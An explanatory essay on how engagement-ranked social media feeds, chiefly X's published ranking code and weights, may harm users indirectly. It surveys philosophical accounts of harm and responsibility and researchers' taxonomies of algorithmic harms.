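# How algorithms harm people indirectly: behavioural shaping, manipulation and the contest for attention with AI takeover

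## How ranking algorithms choose what people see

Some algorithms harm people directly, as when a bank's software wrongly refuses someone a loan. Critics say others do so indirectly, by selecting what people see and so changing what they do, believe or want in ways that lead to harm. The algorithms most often accused are ranking systems, which score possible items (posts, videos, products) for a particular user and show the highest-scoring ones first. Ranking systems run the main feeds on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter). *Automated Trouble* (Saurwein and Spencer‐Smith, 2021) reported that 2.7 billion people used at least one of Facebook's applications.

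Researchers disagree about how much harm algorithms cause indirectly and who is to blame for it. They also disagree about how much attention this harm deserves compared with a more dramatic worry, that future AI systems might seize control from humans. Both disputes are hard to understand without knowing roughly what a ranking system does between someone opening an app and seeing a post.

### From candidates to a feed

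X is an unusually well-documented example because the company keeps publishing its code. Twitter released parts of its ranking code in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. In January 2026, X released code for its current "For You" feed, as PPC Land's *X’s algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports, and it followed with a far larger release in August 2026. According to Twitter's 2023 account, quoted in the blog post *Twitter’s Recommendation Algorithm* (2023), the system fetched posts from different sources, ranked them with a machine-learning model, then filtered out some, such as posts the user had already seen. The newer system follows roughly the same steps.

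No system can study every post on a platform in the time a feed takes to load, so it first draws up a shortlist using less computation. In its notes on the code, X says the shortlist includes posts from accounts the user follows and from everyone else. To find posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, software turns the user's history and each post into lists of numbers, then uses them to pick out likely matches. This yields a few thousand candidates, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walkthrough of the August code.

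A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, then estimates how likely the user is to respond to each candidate post in each of several dozen ways, such as liking it, replying to it, sending it to a friend or following its author. These include negative responses, such as muting the author or reporting the post. The network also estimates how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post. None of these estimates measures whether the post is true or benefits the user.

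The system now has dozens of predictions for every post and needs one number to sort by. It gets that number from a simple formula:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each response)

A weight is a number that the company sets, and it fixes how much a response counts. Unwelcome responses get negative weights.

An invented example shows how the weights can change the order of posts. Post A has a 10% chance of getting a like from a certain user and a 1% chance of getting a reply. Post B has a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, A scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 and B scores 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09, so A goes first. If a reply instead counts ten times as much as a like, A scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and B scores 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45. B now goes first because someone changed the weights, even though no one picked it for its content. The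 order flips once a reply counts for more than about 1.67 likes.

X's code adjusts posts' scores before choosing which to show. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, with a floor of 25%, so that one busy account cannot fill the screen. Posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score. The system then picks the top 50 posts, runs them through separate rules for spam and other unwanted material, and shows 35. These rules are stricter for posts from accounts the user does not follow, so a post can be removed from recommendations and still reach its author's followers. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X has also begun to show people the labels that may limit the visibility of their own posts.

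### Real weights

The ten-to-one ratio in the example is plausible. For the 2023 release, Social Media Today lists a weight of 13.5 for a predicted reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with. *What Can We Learn From Twitter’s Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that a like had half the weight of a retweet (Twitter's term for passing a post on), which puts a like at 0.5.

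Outsiders have found such files hard to read. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics valued a reply at 27 retweets, twice the other figure of 13.5. The center may have mistakenly compared replies with likes, since 13.5 is 27 times the weight of a like. Another list in circulation at the time, which *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* reproduces, reversed the order, giving likes a boost of 30 and replies a boost of 1.

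The 2023 numbers are out of date. The August 2026 release included the parameters that weight the different signals, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, and X has kept changing them since. The table compares the August weights with those of late 2026. The figures come from *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a user who goes through each release with an AI model's help. The last two columns come from dividing these figures.

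| Predicted response | Weight, August 2026 | Weight, late 2026 | In likes, August | In likes, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 | 1 | 1 |
| Reply to an original post, where user and author follow each other | 20 | 20 | 40 | 28 |
| Copying the post's link | 20 | 20 | 40 | 28 |
| Marking the post "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 | −86 | −79 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | −234 | −468 | −331 |

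An ordinary reply, without the mutual follow, had a weight of 5 in August, ten times that of a like.

Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts. Mick correctly describes the penalty for "not interested" as rising. It has gone up in several steps since August, but the weight of a like has gone up faster, so the penalty is now slightly smaller relative to a like.

The weights in the last two columns multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of what has already happened. One report therefore does not cancel 468 likes, as some people claimed when they saw the August figures. Reports are rare, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that a user will report a post takes about 0.023 off its score, while a 10% chance of a like adds 0.05 at the August weight. Rare responses get large weights partly because they would otherwise barely affect the score.

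Twitter's 2023 code release left out key parameters and the data, as NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics complained. The data may be the bigger omission. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* points out that two models that learn from the same data by different methods will generally behave more alike than two that use one method on different data. The 2026 releases are much fuller, but readers still cannot check that X's servers run exactly the published code. The weights are good evidence of the kind of choice a company makes, but weaker evidence of what any one user saw on a given day.

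### Why companies rank for engagement

All the responses in the formula are forms of engagement, meaning measured user responses such as clicks, likes, replies and watch time. Engagement is the usual objective of a ranking system, the quantity it is designed to maximise. *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (404 Media, 2026) reports on a paper by Ziv Epstein and co-authors, which found that X's feed put engagement above everything else.

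Advertising revenue explains a good deal of this. Social media platforms charge most users nothing and depend on targeted advertising, as Saurwein and Spencer‐Smith describe. The longer people stay on a site, the more advertisements they see, and each click adds to the data that advertisers pay to use for targeting. After ranking posts, X's code reorders them so that advertisements appear next to suitable ones.

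Clicks are also easier to collect than opinions. Platforms can record them automatically, within seconds, from every user. To find out whether someone was glad to have seen a post, platforms have to ask, and most people ignore surveys. X's code does include a place for a survey, twelfth in the feed. Whether clicks are a fair guide to what people want is contested.

Companies can also choose which kinds of engagement to favour. In October 2026 Musk said that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether a user reads a post to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). In the August code, each predicted second of viewing had a weight of 0.004, so 125 seconds added as much to a post's score as a like predicted with certainty. A feed that gave more weight to reading time would reward different posts, and soon different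 writers, than one that gave more weight to replies.

Ranking also benefits users. A chronological feed, the obvious alternative, shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first, which favours whoever posts most often and most recently. Someone who follows 500 accounts and looks once a day would see the past hour's chatter and miss a friend's wedding photograph from that morning. Ranking can put that photograph near the top. It can also show strangers' posts on subjects the user cares about, which would appear in a chronological feed only if a followed account shared them.

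### The feedback loop

The system records what each user does with their feed. Recent responses change which posts it fetches for that user next time, and the company retrains the model on everyone's accumulated responses. This creates a feedback loop in which the system's choices change people's behaviour, and that behaviour becomes the data for its next choices. Matias and Wright (2022), in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops*, stress that such a loop can change an algorithm without further work by engineers.

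Matias and Wright give the example of Reddit in 2014, when stolen intimate photographs of the actor Jennifer Lawrence spread across the site. People clicked on the pictures and voted them up, so Reddit's ranking showed them to more people, who also clicked. A feedback loop can also involve just one person. A phone keyboard suggests words, the writer accepts them, the keyboard adapts to the resulting messages, and the writing becomes less creative. The effects are not always bad. Matias and Wright credit the same mechanism with helping Black Lives Matter activists reach a wide public in 2020.

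The people who write posts adapt too. If the algorithm values a predicted reply as much as many likes, they can get their posts ranked higher by prompting replies. In November 2026 X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, and a post with the reply label is supposed to get no ranking credit for its predicted replies. Mick thinks the penalty is probably in use but could not confirm it, because one switch is missing from the public code. Such fixes don't always work as intended. After pressure from groups concerned with self-harm and eating disorders, Instagram restricted searches for harmful material in 2012, but accounts promoting self-harm and eating disorders adapted and gained popularity.

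A ranking model also gets no responses to learn from when nobody sees a post. To offset this slightly, X's August code can move one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers up to about fifteenth place in a feed.

The feedback loop between what people click and what they are shown makes harm hard to measure. If people with angry feeds are angrier than other people, the feed may have made them angry, or they may have been angry already and clicked accordingly, so that the system is only showing them what their past behaviour predicts. Observational comparisons of users cannot distinguish between these explanations.

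A randomised experiment can show how a ranking algorithm affects people. Researchers randomly assign people to different treatments, such as a ranked feed or a chronological one. Because the groups start out alike on average, a later difference too large to be due to chance is the effect of the treatment.

Studies often give the size of an effect in standard deviations, which measure how widely people differ on whatever is being studied. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

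Even a good experiment that compares two groups of users with different feeds can miss some of the effects of ranking. If ranking changes what everybody posts, both groups are affected, so comparing them will not reveal the change.

### The ethics of algorithms as a field

Scholarly concern about these problems is fairly recent. *The Ethics of Algorithms*, an influential 2016 review by Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues, sorted the concerns then current into six kinds. Three were about evidence: an algorithm may act on inconclusive correlations, on reasoning that nobody can inspect, or on poor data. Two were about consequences, namely unfair outcomes and "transformative effects", which included threats to privacy and personal autonomy. The sixth was the difficulty of tracing who is responsible when something goes wrong.

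The early discussion included the idea that software might change people as well as misjudge them, but much of it was about bias, opacity and privacy. The cases of the time encouraged this. Also in 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, wrongly marked black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. A case like that has an identifiable victim and a decision that can be compared with what later happened.

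Ranking systems don't fit the pattern well. When Matias and Wright wrote in 2022, discussions of algorithms and justice still often focused on bias and accuracy. They argued that bias is the right test for a judge, who ought to be impartial, but not for a system that works more like a mirror of what people already do. The mirror comparison somewhat understates the companies' responsibility, since someone sets the weights, but the point about bias still holds. If Reddit had spread stolen photographs of famous men just as widely, its ranking would have been more even-handed, but Lawrence would have suffered the same harm.

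## What makes a harm indirect

Reddit's ranking harmed Jennifer Lawrence only because many people chose to click on stolen photographs of her and vote them up. Anyone who blames the ranking has to explain how a system can harm a person through other people's actions, which requires an account of harm and careful use of the word "indirect".

### Worse off than what?

The dominant accounts of harm compare what happened with what would otherwise have happened. On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if it makes their life go worse on the whole than it otherwise would have. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states this more exactly: an event is harmful overall for a person if and only if they are better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur than they are as a result of it. A possible world is a way things might have gone, and the closest is the one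 most like ours.

Comparing someone's life before and after the event seems to give wrong answers, although it would be simpler. The philosopher Alastair Norcross imagines a doctor treating a dying patient whose pain is getting worse. The treatment leaves the patient in more pain than before but in less pain than the untreated illness would have caused, so the doctor has helped. Likewise, a girl who is unhappier at 15 than she was at 13 might have become unhappier even without Instagram. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) defends the before-and-after comparison against such cases, but few philosophers take that comparison seriously.

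The definition concerns overall harm. A vaccination hurts a child's arm but is still good for the child. Similarly, a feed might cause a user to lose sleep but also help her find a job.

It is much harder to say what "otherwise" means for a feed. Suppose we could score a user's wellbeing out of 100, and she would score 50 with no feed, 54 with a chronological feed and 60 with the best feed the company could feasibly build. With her actual feed, which is ranked for engagement, she scores 52. She is better off than with no feed, but worse off than with either of the other feeds. Whether the company has harmed her depends on the baseline, meaning the situation we compare with her actual one, and the definition does not specify a baseline.

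Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, discusses three baselines that Norcross considered for judging whether an act harms someone: the agent does nothing, the agent was never there, or the agent does whatever he would most likely have done instead. Both philosophers reject the last. Suppose a violent basketball coach chokes a woman, and would have done something even worse to her if he hadn't been taking anger-management classes. Under that baseline, the choking counts as a benefit to her. A company could likewise make a bad feed count as a benefit by having a worse one ready to launch instead.

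They disagree about the other two. In Norcross's example, a victim is about to suffer agony, and a passer-by can reduce it by pressing one of a hundred buttons. Button 0 prevents all the pain, while button 99 makes it very slightly milder. She presses 99. Norcross thinks she clearly harms the victim. Eggleston replies that only a monster would choose that button, but that she still benefits the victim, because he would have suffered more if she had done nothing. If Eggleston is right, a company whose feed is barely better than no feed harms nobody overall, but it may still deserve severe criticism for passing over better designs.

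Norcross's own solution is to let the context of the conversation determine which alternative an act is compared with. Eggleston objects that the same act could then be a harm in Monday's conversation and not in Tuesday's, even if everyone knew all the facts on both days. Whoever is right, research on feeds should name the alternative it uses. An experiment that pays people to leave a platform uses no feed as its baseline, while one that switches them to a chronological feed uses the chronological feed. Neither measures how far a company has fallen short of the best feed it could build.

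Using the best feasible feed as the baseline also risks treating every failure to help as a harm. Hanna discusses a case in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Hanna thinks Batman slightly harms Robin by changing his mind, if Robin would otherwise have got the clubs. But Batman doesn't necessarily harm Robin by deciding not to give him the Batmobile, because Robin was probably never going to get it. By this reasoning, users can't claim harm just because a better feed is possible. They have a stronger claim if the company built the better feed, intended to launch it and dropped it when engagement fell.

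Competition between platforms complicates the comparison further. If TikTok had not shown a boy a dangerous stunt, Instagram might have shown it to him an hour later, leaving him no better off. Philosophers call this the preemption problem, and Carlson (2018) doubts that making the comparison explicitly contrastive helps much. Hanna thinks such cases don't refute the account, because harm overall can be distinguished from harm in some respect.

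Daniel Immerman's variant of the account compares an act with doing nothing. In *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg argue that it fails when someone performs several actions at once. Platforms routinely do this when they both host and rank people's photographs. If a platform had done neither, its users would also have lost the photographs, so the benefit of hosting could hide a loss from ranking.

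LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) describes a paper in which Adam Wingårdh objects that in most cases of harm, ordinary ones included, it is neither true nor false that the victim would otherwise have been better off. There may be no fact, for example, about what a particular woman would have done with the two hours she spent on TikTok last Tuesday. An experiment can still show that people given a different feed do better on average, which may be all a critic of the feed needs.

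### Four meanings of "indirect"

Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) write in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* that separating direct from indirect impacts is "trickier than first meets the eye". One of their examples of harm is a wrongful arrest after a faulty face-recognition match, which looks direct even though a police officer has to make the arrest. Part of the difficulty is that "indirect" has at least four meanings.

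An algorithm can harm people through their own choices. For *Do algorithms shape character?*, Magalhães (2018) interviewed a man in São Paulo, whom he calls Cesar, about his use of Facebook. Cesar had seldom written about politics until one of his posts got more than 17,000 reactions. To stay visible, he began posting several times a week and learned that attacking politicians worked. He came to think that this was "not really honest" and cut back. The harm was indirect because Facebook's ranking rewarded him for acting against his own standards, but he chose what to post. If Facebook had deleted his account by mistake, it would have harmed him directly.

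An algorithm can also harm people indirectly through other people's choices. Magalhães interviewed a conservative woman, Sheila, who called feminists "potential whores" on Facebook. She told him she didn't really believe this of all feminists, but that it was what went viral. The victims are the women she insulted. The harm would have been direct if Facebook's software had written the insult, for example in an automatic caption on a woman's photograph.

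Sometimes a harm consists of many tiny effects added together. A feed might keep each user on the app a few minutes longer than they would like. No single user loses much, whereas a faulty billing system might take a month's wages from one customer.

Finally, an algorithm can harm people indirectly by changing social conditions. If a feed favours posts that provoke replies, politicians and newspapers may start to write provocatively everywhere, and the resulting politics affects even people who have never opened the app. By contrast, a program that wrongly removed someone's name from the electoral roll would harm that person directly.

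One case can involve several of these routes. The Reddit users who voted for Lawrence's photographs made their own choices, and almost any single vote would have made little difference. Cesar's and Sheila's stories show how the first two routes can work, but we can't tell how common such harm is from two people's accounts of their own motives.

### The case as an argument

With these distinctions in place, the case against ranking systems can take the form of five claims.

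1. A ranking system selects what people see by predicting how they will respond.
2. This selection changes what some people do, believe or want.
3. Some of these changes leave people worse off than they would otherwise have been.
4. The system's designers can foresee this harm and avoid it.
5. The designers therefore bear responsibility for it.

Claim 1 is empirical, and X's published code supports it for that platform. Claim 2 is also empirical but much harder to establish, because people's existing tastes determine what the system shows them.

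Claim 3 is partly moral. Experiments can measure sleep or mood, but someone has to decide what counts as worse and choose the baseline. A man whose feed makes him angry enough to join a political campaign may believe his life has improved. Claim 4 is mostly about what designers know and can build, but the word "avoid" also involves a moral judgement. A company could avoid almost any harm by shutting down, so someone has to decide how much it should give up.

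Claim 5 is moral, and deriving it from the other four requires a further principle, roughly that people are responsible for harm they contribute to if they could have foreseen it and avoided it without an unreasonable burden. The harm that occurred must also be the harm that designers could have foreseen. For example, a warning from a company's own researchers about teenagers' sleep would not show that the company could have foreseen an effect on an election.

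### Does a user's free choice end the company's responsibility?

Defenders of the platforms can accept the first four claims and reject the fifth, arguing that nobody forces users to scroll, click or insult each other. Criminal and civil law in Britain and America recognise a similar idea, the voluntary intervention principle. *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (Bazargan-Forward, 2016) quotes the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré on this principle. A second person's "free, deliberate and informed" act normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility, provided that the two aren't acting together and that the second either intends the harm or recklessly risks it.

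These conditions are hard to meet. A student who scrolls until two in the morning does not intend to fail her exam, and she may know little about how the app chooses the next video. The principle fits Sheila much better, since she knew what she was doing and meant to insult people. It therefore protects a company better when users harm others than when they harm themselves, where consent is the better defence. An adult may waste her evenings if she likes, and offering her a way to do it does not obviously wrong her.

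In *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation*, Abrams (2023) gives a more careful account of why responsibility stops where it does. On this account, we start from the injury and trace its causes backwards until we reach causes sufficient to "absorb" the responsibility. A remote cause escapes responsibility because nearer causes have absorbed it, and distance alone does not matter. If one student loses a night's sleep, her own decision may well be enough to absorb the responsibility. But if a company changes its weights and a million people start losing sleep the same week, stopping at their individual decisions is less convincing, because those separate choices don't explain why so many people changed at once.

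One reply critics can make is that the harm was foreseeable. In Bazargan-Forward's example, a construction worker negligently leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. Although the vandal acts freely, if she escapes, her victims can still demand compensation from the worker, who was in a position to know the risk. Bazargan-Forward thinks the vandal commits the greater wrong, partly because she makes the worker a contributor to damage he never wanted, but this does not make the worker less blameworthy.

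A second person's choice usually lowers the risk that the first person creates. If leaving the keys creates a 10% chance of theft, and a thief has a 50% chance of causing damage, the worker creates only a 5% risk of damage. But on a large platform, tiny risks add up. Parfit (1984) points out in *Reasons and Persons* that nuclear engineers must not ignore a one-in-a-million daily chance that a component will fail disastrously, because with many such components in many reactors, a disaster will soon happen. If a feed had a one-in-a-million chance each day of leading a given user to serious harm, 100 million daily users would mean about 100 cases a day. The company could predict that some users would be harmed, even though it could not know which ones.

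However, being able to foresee a harm is not enough to make someone responsible for it. Carmakers can foresee that some drivers will kill people, but we don't usually hold them responsible for every death. Ranking also has several benefits to weigh against the risk, whereas leaving keys in a bulldozer has none.

The company's design choices strengthen the case. The construction worker merely left an opportunity for someone else, whereas a platform's feedback loop promotes whatever gets responses. *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms* objects to punishing people for merely influencing others' crimes, and gives the example of beggars whose presence supposedly signals to criminals that nobody is policing an area. A beggar gains nothing from the burglaries and doesn't change how he begs to encourage more of them. A company is much more closely involved in the harm than the beggar if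 it gives replies more weight, sees that insults are spreading as a result, and keeps the weight because replies bring in advertising money.

The legal theorists Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch offer a general test along these lines. According to Ferzan (2013), in *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point*, they ask whether we can fairly attribute the later harm to the first person, and they give no special status to another person's intervening choice. Attribution becomes harder as the harm becomes more remote. Ferzan complains that they never properly explain what makes conduct wrongful, and without that explanation the test can't settle the hard cases about feeds. It is also a test for criminal punishment, and a company may be morally responsible for much that nobody should prosecute.

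Courts have sometimes held people responsible for distant consequences of their acts. In *Henningsen v. Markowitz*, a New York court held a shop owner responsible for a child's injury even though four people had intervened over many months. The court asked whether the force he had set in motion had "come to rest in a position of apparent safety". *Proximate Cause Explained* gives reasons to doubt that this test explains the decision. But if we applied the test to ranking, a system that keeps retraining on users' clicks would arguably never come to rest.

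Another reply is that some users are too vulnerable to make a fully free and informed choice. A 12-year-old is one example, and someone recovering from an eating disorder may be another. The feedback loop can make their position worse, for instance by showing more diet videos to a user who finds them hard to resist. This reply is strong for such users but weak for an ordinary adult who wishes he had gone to bed earlier.

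Users still have some choice in how they respond. Cesar and Sheila understood Facebook's incentives in similar ways, yet he restrained himself and she carried on. Magalhães warns that companies can use this freedom as a pretext for shifting the blame to users. Both points seem right. When a user has a choice, the company and the user usually share responsibility, and the company's share is larger if it knowingly tuned the system to encourage the harmful response.

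### Adding up small losses

Suppose a change to a feed keeps 100 million people on an app five minutes longer than they want every day. Each person loses about 30 hours a year. Together they lose 500 million minutes a day, or roughly 950 years. This total makes a trivial annoyance look like a disaster, and it is unclear whether we should take it seriously.

Parfit's best-known discussion of tiny harms begins with a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference to the victim, but together they cause severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand victims' machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls these the Harmless Torturers and thinks they act just as wrongly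 as they did before.

Parfit gives two possible explanations of why each torturer acts wrongly. If pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, each torturer adds a little to a thousand people's pain and so causes a great deal of suffering in total. If it can't, each still acts wrongly because he belongs to a group that together causes great suffering. To choose between them, Parfit imagines that only one torturer turns up for work and presses his button, and that his victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. Parfit is inclined to think this wrong too, but he knows that many people disagree, so he recommends the group explanation as less controversial. In a later printing, he says that he prefers to appeal to the effects of single acts, since he doubts that it matters whether a person adds to harm done by others or by nature.

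A company that makes thousands of small ranking decisions about the same user resembles a torturer under the old method. It can't excuse itself by saying each decision was trivial, because it made all of them. A dozen apps from different companies that each take five minutes a day from the same person are more like the Harmless Torturers. Each company can truthfully say it took almost nothing, although she loses an hour a day in total.

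The sum of 950 years differs from both cases because its losses fall on different people. McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, shows why this matters by imagining a thousand "Inflictors", each of whom gives a barely noticeable shock to a thousand people. No two Inflictors share a victim, so a million people each feel one faint pain and nobody suffers agony. McMahan assumes that the Harmless Torturers' shocks are barely noticeable too, so each Inflictor causes as much total pain as each Harmless Torturer. Yet what the Inflictors do seems much less wrong, and McMahan thinks this would be hard to deny even if each had five thousand victims. In his view, how wrong it is to contribute to someone's suffering depends partly on how badly off that person is.

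If McMahan is right, losing 950 years in five-minute pieces is nothing like ending a dozen 80-year lives. His view also makes the average of five minutes misleading. It could mean that all 100 million people lose five minutes, or that 99 million lose nothing and one million lose more than eight hours a day, which is far worse. A company that reports only average time on its app leaves out the most important figure, which is how many people lose hours a day.

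Another objection is that five minutes is too little to count as harm. Hanna points out that defenders of the counterfactual account could add a minimum size for harms. Parfit argues against ignoring small effects by imagining a thousand wounded men in a desert, in great pain from thirst, and a thousand people who can each add a pint of water to a cart. The men will share the water equally, and he assumes it won't affect their health. Once the cart holds a hundred pints, nobody would notice the effect of one more. If unnoticeable changes can't matter, the 101st pint relieves no thirst, and neither does any later one. It would follow that a full pint each is no better than a tenth of a pint, which is absurd. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, connects the problem with the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak, which caused deaths and illnesses and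 also had allegedly imperceptible but slightly harmful effects on many people.

Anyone who adds up small losses must also add up small gains. If ranking saves the same 100 million people six minutes a day of searching for posts they want, the total comes out in the company's favour. Designers can use such sums to compare two versions of a feed if they include the benefits and check who bears the losses. The sums are poor evidence that anyone has been seriously harmed.

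### Harm without an obvious culprit

The five-part argument is a way to find designers to hold responsible. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) think that this kind of search often stops too early. They say AI risks are usually divided into accidents, in which a system behaves in an unintended way, and misuse, in which someone uses it unethically. Both categories concern the last step before the harm. They add structural risk, which arises when technology changes people's circumstances and incentives, or when existing incentives lead people to build or use it dangerously.

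Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent but still debated interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to cause the war. The trains worked properly and nobody misused them. A feed that maximises engagement may likewise do what its designers intended, for users with no bad motives, and still make public life worse.

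Incentives can also explain what first looks like an accident. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

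Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that changing one person's or company's behaviour would often leave the risk much the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off. For feeds, this challenges claim 4. If one company gave up some engagement and its users moved to a rival, the rival would cause the harm instead. Rules that bind all the companies might then work better than blaming one. Tech Policy Press' *Platform-Enabled Structural Harms* argues similarly that responses to abuse on platforms must go beyond finding a single wrongdoer, partly because American law shields the companies from liability.

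However, calling a harm "structural" can excuse too much. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarks that the word suggests no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Uber's engineers were under pressure, but they still turned off the brake, and someone likewise sets the weights in a feed.

In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) classifies harms by who suffers them. She defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, which is narrower than the counterfactual account because it requires a wrong. Hanna thinks our tendency to call acts harmful because we disapprove of them misleads us. If police use a biased face-recognition system, a Black man whom it misidentifies suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms to everyone like him. Smuha adds societal harm, because everyone, including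 people whose faces the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats people equally.

Smuha insists that this last interest goes beyond the sum of individual interests, though one might object that it still belongs to individuals, just a great many of them. Her legal point applies in both cases, because courts usually require a particular person to show a particular injury. She identifies three obstacles to meeting that requirement. The knowledge gap problem is that people often don't know that a system has harmed them. The threshold problem is that a harm may be too small to be worth a lawsuit, as with five minutes a day. The egocentrism problem arises when people accept a practice because they benefit from it, although others bear some of the harm. For instance, a user may agree to let a company collect her data, and the company may use what it learns to target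 someone who never agreed.

Smuha looks to environmental law for remedies, since pollution also builds up slowly from many sources and reaches people who had no part in it. European law requires impact assessments before some projects begin, and lets people challenge certain public decisions without proving personal harm. A European agency also monitors the environment. A similar agency for AI would need something to measure, and Smuha admits that damage to democracy or the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill. She suggests breaking these concepts down into more concrete parts, as existing indexes of the rule of law do.

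## How researchers classify algorithmic harms

To monitor indirect harms, an agency would first need names for them. Several research groups have published taxonomies, which sort harms into named categories so that engineers, auditors and lawmakers can look for the same things. Some sort harms by the kind of damage, others by how an algorithm helps to cause it.

Suppose a 15-year-old girl watches a workout video to the end. Her video app shows her more workouts, then low-calorie recipes, then diaries by people who eat almost nothing for days. She watches those too, and two months later she is skipping meals and hiding it from her parents. Hardly any of the videos break the app's rules. Nobody at the company wants her to stop eating, and the ranking system is working as designed. The harm is indirect because it comes about through a series of small choices she makes herself.

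### Classifying harms by the damage they do

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, set out to learn how computing researchers describe harm. Most of the team worked at Google. They searched a database of computing literature for phrases such as "algorithmic harm", followed up citations and added reports from outside universities, which gave them 172 papers and frameworks. They labelled each description of a harm, then merged similar labels over several rounds until they had five types:

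- Representational harms are demeaning or stereotyped portrayals of a group, as when a search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns disproportionately many pictures of Black women.
- Allocative harms occur when a system unfairly withholds money or opportunities, such as welfare benefits or mortgages.
- Quality-of-service harms occur when a product works worse for some groups. Speech recognition software, for example, has made about 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers.
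- Interpersonal harms include stalking by means of technology, privacy violations, worse health and loss of agency, meaning less control over one's own life.
- Social-system harms affect whole societies. They include the spread of false information, damage to democracy and pollution.

Indirect harms mostly fall into the last two types. Shelby and colleagues describe social-system harms as "often indirectly felt" and say they need not come from a single incident. The girl's case counts as an interpersonal harm, even though she was alone with her phone. Under loss of agency, the team cites research on how feeds may change people's identities, including by promoting an interest in disordered eating. Her skipped meals also count as a harm to her health.

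Interpersonal and social-system harms are much less settled than the other types. Before merging labels, the team had 134 for these two types, compared with 35 for representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms together. This may be partly because of how they searched. Their search phrases included "allocative harm" and "representational harm", which were already standard terms, but nothing about recommendation, engagement or addiction, so the search would tend to find papers about unfairness.

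Abercrombie and colleagues started from events recorded in the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of more than 1,500 incidents and issues compiled from news stories, research and legal documents. Over 25 volunteers, including journalists, lawyers and computer scientists, identified nine types of harm, such as physical, psychological and political, and divided them into 69 specific harms. To test their drafts, members of the group separately classified the same incidents and compared the results, making more than 1,000 classifications of 39 incidents.

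The scheme includes indirect harm in its definitions rather than making it a separate category. Psychological harm covers "direct or indirect impairment" of mental health, and the definitions of societal and environmental harm have similar wording. Nobody can therefore dismiss the girl's case merely because the harm was indirect. But users aren't asked to record which harms were indirect, so they can't easily pick them out later.

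One incident can fall under several harms in this scheme. The girl's case could count as addiction, loss of autonomy and "personal health deterioration", and as damage to public health if the same thing happened to enough teenagers. It would not count as "self-harm", even though she is starving herself, because Abercrombie and colleagues define that as intentionally seeking out or sharing hurtful content about oneself, which she did not do.

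### Classifying harms by how they come about

Saurwein and Spencer‐Smith classified harms by what the algorithm contributes. They collected media reports and academic papers from 2018 and 2019 about Facebook, YouTube, Instagram and Twitter, and grouped harms that arose in similar ways. This gave them five roles for algorithms:

1. Errors are selections that go against the company's own rules or intentions. Facebook once made a user a "year in review" album that included a picture of his recently deceased child.
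2. Manipulation, in this scheme, means that users trick the algorithm. Members of a German far-right group posted the same hashtags at the same moment to get them into Twitter's list of trends.
3. Reinforcement means that an algorithm strengthens an existing problem, such as hate speech.
4. Enablement means that an algorithm gives someone the tools for a harmful practice. Facebook's advertising system let advertisers hide housing advertisements from ethnic minorities.
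5. Platform power means that algorithms strengthen a company's hold over its users, competitors or markets.

The girl's case falls under at least two of these. Saurwein and Spencer‐Smith put "rabbit holes", in which recommendations become more and more extreme, under reinforcement, and compulsive use under platform power, though they noted that the evidence for it needed more work. If makers of diet videos had learned to game the ranking, the case would also involve manipulation.

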